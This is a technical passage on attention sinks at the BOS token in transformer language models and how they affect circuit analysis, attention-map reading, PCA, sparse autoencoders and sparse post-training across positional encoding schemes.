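*Positional kernels of attention heads* makes the same point about the positional part of a score. That part is defined only up to a constant, so the post applies a softmax to it before comparing queries.

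The gap also determines how much a change in score matters. The table shows the effect of raising a token's score by two points when the query can attend only to that token and the sink.

| Gap to the sink before the change | Token's weight before | Token's weight after |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| −1 | 27% | 73% |
| 4 | 98% | 99.8% |

A two-point change in a token's raw attention score strongly affects its attention weight when the score is close to the sink's, but has very little effect otherwise. Ranking components by how much they change the raw score would treat these cases as equal.

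The gap can also change because the sink's score changes. The neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2 medium turn heads on or off by changing how well the query matches BOS. A researcher who traces only what raises the score on a name would miss them. Tracing $q_i\cdot(k_j-k_1)$, the difference between how well the query matches the name and how well it matches BOS, is safer. In a model that uses rotary encoding, both keys are rotated before the subtraction.

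### Why circuit tools put BOS in front

If a prompt has no BOS token, its first word usually becomes the sink, and massive activations obscure the word's own content. Heads in later layers can then hardly read the word from its own position, though earlier layers may already have copied it to other positions.

Without a BOS token, the sink can spoil a comparison between prompts. If a researcher compares "Mary and John went to the shop" with "John and Mary went to the shop" to see how a model handles names, the swap also changes which name is the sink. With BOS in front, neither name is the sink, and the state at the first position is identical in both prompts.

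TransformerLens, an open-source library that many circuit researchers use, prepends BOS by default, even for models trained without it. According to its documentation, heads often use the first position as a resting place and so lose information about the token there. Starting a prompt with a filler word also gives some protection. In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) began every prompt with "The" so that the words they were studying never came first.

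How much BOS matters depends on the model. GPT-2 forms a sink on whatever token comes first, so BOS mainly keeps meaningful words out of that position. Mistral-7B-v0.3 has almost no sink without BOS, so attention maps made with and without it show heads under quite different conditions. Users can also easily add BOS twice, once in the tokeniser and once in the library. In a rotary model, the second copy's attention output also contains only BOS content, so the two copies may share the sink.

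### Heads that only look idle

A head can attend mostly to the first token throughout one set of prompts and be essential on another. The Llama 2 head, for example, is dormant on Wikipedia text and active on computer code. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose which heads to remove separately for each prompt, so their results do not show that those heads can be removed permanently.

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, give a clearer example of how much depends on the task. They gave Gemma-2 9B prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=?", where the expected answer is 7. With 16 examples in the prompt, the model answered 86% correctly. Six heads carry the "add one" rule from the examples to the question. When they replaced these heads' outputs with the same heads' outputs on ordinary sums, accuracy fell to 0% and the model gave the ordinary answer every time. Replacing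 six random heads made little difference.

One of the six, head 12 in layer 39, has very little effect on ordinary addition, so a researcher who tested only ordinary sums could easily dismiss it. Its small effect doesn't establish that the head attends to BOS on those sums.

Four other heads in the same circuit, all in the last two layers, look idle because they attend mainly to the current token and BOS, yet they are among the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the output. Ye and colleagues call them consolidation heads. When the researchers added these heads' outputs to a simple prompt, the combined effect favoured the ordinary answer and worked against the "add one" heads. The consolidation heads probably read a draft answer from the current token's state, and their weight on BOS may control how strongly they write it, though the researchers consider their exact role unclear.

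Comparing heads by their weights alone avoids depending on a prompt set. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) measures the overlap between the directions one head writes to and the directions a later head reads from. The paper tests whether this overlap picks out the 36 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads that belong to known groups. The method scored 0.395 on average, compared with 0.265 for an older measure and about 0.25 for guessing.

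That is a modest improvement, but the method did highlight head 7 in layer 4, which shares directions with many other heads. Its attention map is nearly diagonal because each token attends mainly to itself, so someone looking only at the map might have overlooked it. Weights can't show at which tokens a head becomes active, so tests on prompts are still needed alongside them.

### Similarity measures, PCA and sparse autoencoders

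Massive activations distort methods that compare or compress the residual stream. Suppose that, at a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the first token of a 64-token text has the two largest values reported there, 2,622 and 1,547, and every other coordinate of every token has a magnitude of 0.2. The first token's vector then has a length of about 3,044, compared with 12.8 for each other token. These lengths and the numbers in the rest of this discussion are calculated from these assumptions, not measured.

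Researchers often represent a text by the average of its token vectors. Here the first token adds a vector of length 48 to that average. If the other tokens' vectors are unrelated, together they add one of length only about 1.6. The averages of two texts would then have a cosine similarity of about 0.999, whatever the texts were about.

Subtracting the average, a common first step, increases the distortion for ordinary tokens. It gives each one the same component of length 48 pointing away from the sink, so two unrelated tokens have a cosine of about 0.93. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which vectors vary most, would also pick out the sink first, because the first token accounts for 99.9% of the total squared length in this text.

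Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Researchers train these networks to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a small number of recognisable features, usually by minimising the squared error. In a text of 64 tokens, a 10% error on the sink's vector would add about nine times as much to the squared error as failing completely on all the other tokens. In a text of 1,024 tokens, it would still add more than half as much. Much of the autoencoder's early training would therefore go towards fitting a vector that is the same in every text.

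Leaving the first position out of the data before averaging, centring or training removes most of this distortion. In models with delimiter sinks, excluding tokens by the length of their vectors works better than excluding them by position. Another option is to rescale all vectors to the same length, so that the sink counts as one token among 64. But a few coordinates can still dominate comparisons between ordinary tokens, as Timkey and van Schijndel found in GPT-2.

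### Attention to BOS as a sign of position

These corrections mostly treat the sink as clutter, but in the acronym circuit, attention to BOS seems to help the model find the right letter.

García-Carrasco and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (" with "WVZ". They wrote 800 prompts with unusual acronyms so that the model couldn't rely on memory. Most of the model's performance on this task comes from four "letter mover" heads, which attend to the capital letter of the right word and copy it. The letters already written can guide these heads to the second and third capitals, but finding the first requires information about which capital came first.

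When the researchers swapped GPT-2's position vectors for the first and third capitals, the attention of the main letter mover, head 11 in layer 8, hardly changed. This suggests that these vectors are not the head's main source of position information. They then considered attention to BOS, which tends to fall along a text because later tokens have more tokens to attend to. With BOS in front, the three capitals are at positions 3, 5 and 7, so a head that spread its attention evenly would give BOS 1/3, 1/5 and 1/7 of its weight. Later heads could use these differences to tell the capitals apart.

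To test this, they swapped the attention weights from the first and third capitals to BOS, one head at a time, and measured how this changed the model's preference for the correct letter. They then made the swap simultaneously in every head where it had reduced that preference by at least 1%, and looked at the letter mover again.

The exchange shifted the letter mover's attention more than swapping the position vectors had, mainly for the first letter. When the researchers combined the two changes, the model's average prediction for the first letter switched from the first word's capital to the third's. They report this switch for the combined change, so attention to BOS may not be enough to cause it alone.

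Swapping the weights of neighbouring capitals had almost no effect, which the researchers attribute to the shorter distance. That can't be the whole explanation if the heads attend roughly evenly, because swapping 1/3 and 1/5 changes the weights about 70% as much as swapping 1/3 and 1/7. The researchers also chose the heads for the final test because the swap had already harmed the predictions. Swapping weights in the same number of randomly chosen heads would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model in general.

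The exchange apparently alters only the two weights on BOS, so within that head it changes only how much of the BOS vector each capital receives. That vector has a small norm and is the same in every prompt, but later heads can evidently respond to how much of it has reached a token, so attending to BOS is only approximately a no-op.

Standard checks on a circuit can miss this route. García-Carrasco and colleagues confirmed their circuit by keeping eight heads and replacing every other head's output with its average over the prompts, and performance held up. All the prompts have the same layout, so a head's attention to BOS at the first capital should be similar in each. If the researchers averaged separately at each position, the replaced heads would still have supplied the information about position, so the circuit could depend on the average outputs of heads it excludes.

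### BOS as a stock of prior counts

Induction heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Elhage and colleagues observed that when these heads find no match, they attend to the first token and do nothing. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) show that attending to the first token can also improve the prediction.

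Each sequence in the experiments follows its own random rule, in which the last two tokens determine the probabilities of the next one. The vocabulary $V$ has five tokens, A to E. A model can estimate the rule by finding earlier places where the same two tokens occurred and counting what came next. But if the pair has occurred only three times, followed twice by A and once by B, simple counting gives C, D and E zero probability.

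Statisticians avoid this by adding a small number $\alpha$ to every count. If $N(m)$ is the number of times token $m$ followed the pair and $N$ is the total, the estimate becomes

$$
P(m)=\frac{N(m)+\alpha}{N+\alpha|V|}
$$

A two-layer transformer can use BOS to add the same amount to every token's count. The first layer records at each position which tokens came just before it. In the second layer, a head gives every exact match the same score and gives BOS a fixed score, set so that BOS gets as much attention as $\alpha|V|$ matches. The BOS vector divides this contribution equally among all tokens in the vocabulary.

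With $\alpha=1$, BOS counts as five matches. In the example, the head puts 5/8 of its weight on BOS, and the probabilities become 3/8 for A, 2/8 for B and 1/8 for each of the others. With no matches, all the weight is on BOS and the model's prediction is uniform. With 45 matches, BOS gets 10% of the weight. The weight on BOS is therefore higher when the text contains less evidence.

D'Angelo and colleagues found that trained models with BOS made nearly optimal predictions on this task and had attention patterns like those of the construction. In a second task, where pairs that end in the same token tend to have similar continuations, the models also put weight on partial matches.

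Norm-weighting would understate what BOS does here, because a vector that spreads a small amount over many options can be short and still matter. The BOS vector has five entries of 1/5 and a length of only 0.45, compared with 1 for an ordinary token, yet it supplies 5/8 of the total probability in the example.

The researchers fixed the BOS vector at these equal shares throughout training. The experiment shows that a model can use BOS this way when its vector is suitable, but not that large language models learn such a vector. The very short value vectors usually found on the first token suggest that many heads in those models attend to BOS mainly to add little to the output.

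In the off-by-one circuit, most of the attention to BOS does seem to have no effect on the answer. Ye and colleagues found that it mostly occurs at positions that don't affect the answer. At the final equals sign, where the model has to respond, the "add one" heads attend to the earlier answers. The researchers judged this from the attention maps and did not change the weights on BOS, so they could have missed a small effect like the one in the acronym circuit. Still, it is sensible to look first at the positions that affect the answer when reading any map with a sink.

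### Sparse post-training

Instead of correcting the map, one can retrain the model so that its maps are easier to read. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, add a gate to every pair of tokens that attention can connect:

$$
\text{head}_i=W_O\sum_{j\le i}G_{ij}A_{ij}v_j,\qquad G_{ij}=\begin{cases}1&\text{with probability }\text{sigmoid}(q_i\cdot k_j)\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}
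$$

Training penalises open gates as long as the model's loss stays close to its original value. GPT-2 small had an original loss of 3.48 and a target of 3.50, and it kept 0.22% of its connections after retraining. The causal mask allows 2,080 pairs in a 64-token text, so if the percentage counts only those pairs, about five connections per head stay open. OLMo-7B had an original loss of 2.25 and a target of 2.29, and it kept 0.44%.

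In the retrained GPT-2, attention to BOS was mostly in the first three layers and was close to zero from layer 5 on (counting from 0). In the original model, it stayed high through the later layers. The no-op account predicts this difference, since a head in the retrained model can close all its gates and write nothing.

The sink may still be present in the softmax weights, however, because the gates act after the softmax. A head could put most of its weight on BOS and then close the gate for that token. If Draye and colleagues measured attention after the gates, a value near zero would show that BOS no longer contributes to the output, but not that the scores have changed. Measuring the softmax weights before the gates would show whether the sink remains.

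Circuits also became smaller. In a task where GPT-2 copies a letter from earlier in the prompt, 9 heads accounted for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original model. Across several tasks in both models, the circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

Most of the reduction in the size of these circuits must come from something other than the loss of the sink. The first column contains 64 of the 2,080 pairs in a 64-token map, or 3%, so removing it entirely would leave 97% of the connections. The method for ranking components also gives the sink little importance, because it replaces a component's activity with its activity on an altered prompt, and the BOS vector is the same in both prompts.

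The penalty on open gates is a more likely cause, because it pushes the model to do each task with as few connections as possible. A softmax head that attends mostly to a sink also picks up a little from every other token, and these small contributions from many heads can enlarge a circuit. A closed gate removes them completely. To separate the effects, one could measure circuits in a model that has gates but no penalty for opening them. This model should lose its sink but keep most of its other connections.

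The small circuits describe the retrained model and may not apply to the original. Draye and colleagues compared the two versions of GPT-2 on two tasks and found that only about 40% to 50% of the most important heads were the same. Individual connections overlapped by 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly paired heads. Sparse post-training is useful for building a model that is easier to study, but it can't correct a misreading of the original model.

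### Checks that depend on the positional scheme

Norm-weighting works the same way under all the common positional encoding schemes, because none of them rotates or penalises the value vectors. Tests of whether a head attends to the first position because it is first carry over less well between schemes.

The repeated-token test seems a natural way to isolate the effect of position, and in GPT-2 the resulting map fairly represents a head's preference for certain positions. In rotary models, the test itself removes the sink, so a flat map doesn't mean the head has no sink on ordinary text. Sequences of different random tokens are a better test here because they remove meaning but leave the first position recognisable.

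For GPT-2's first layer, the same information is available without running the test. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* splits each exponentiated score into a factor $p_i$ for the position and a factor for the token, and then computes

$$
\text{pos}_i=\frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}
$$

This is the attention each position would get if all the tokens were identical. By the later layers, where GPT-2's sinks are strongest, the MLP blocks have already combined position with content, so the two are harder to separate.

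The table lists how the checks differ.

| Scheme | One token repeated | Direct test of what marks the sink | Precaution when comparing scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | Most sinks remain | Swap the position vectors at the input | Ignore terms that are the same for every key |
| Rotary | Sink disappears on long repeats | Make a later token attend only to itself | Rotate the keys first |
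| ALiBi | Sink disappears | Make a later token attend only to itself | Include the distance penalty |
| NoPE | Attention is exactly even | Make a later token attend only to itself | None specific to the scheme |

Kiya and colleagues ran the self-attention test only in rotary models. It should also work with ALiBi and NoPE, since the causal mask marks the first position in the same way.

For an ALiBi head with a steep distance penalty, the norm of the output vector is a better guide to whether the head is active than the weight on the first token. In a long text, that weight can be low even when the head is inactive, because the head may put most of its attention on a nearby token instead. The same applies to GPT-OSS, where an inactive head can put its attention on a learned score that belongs to no token. Rescaling the weights on the real tokens to add up to one would hide that inactivity.
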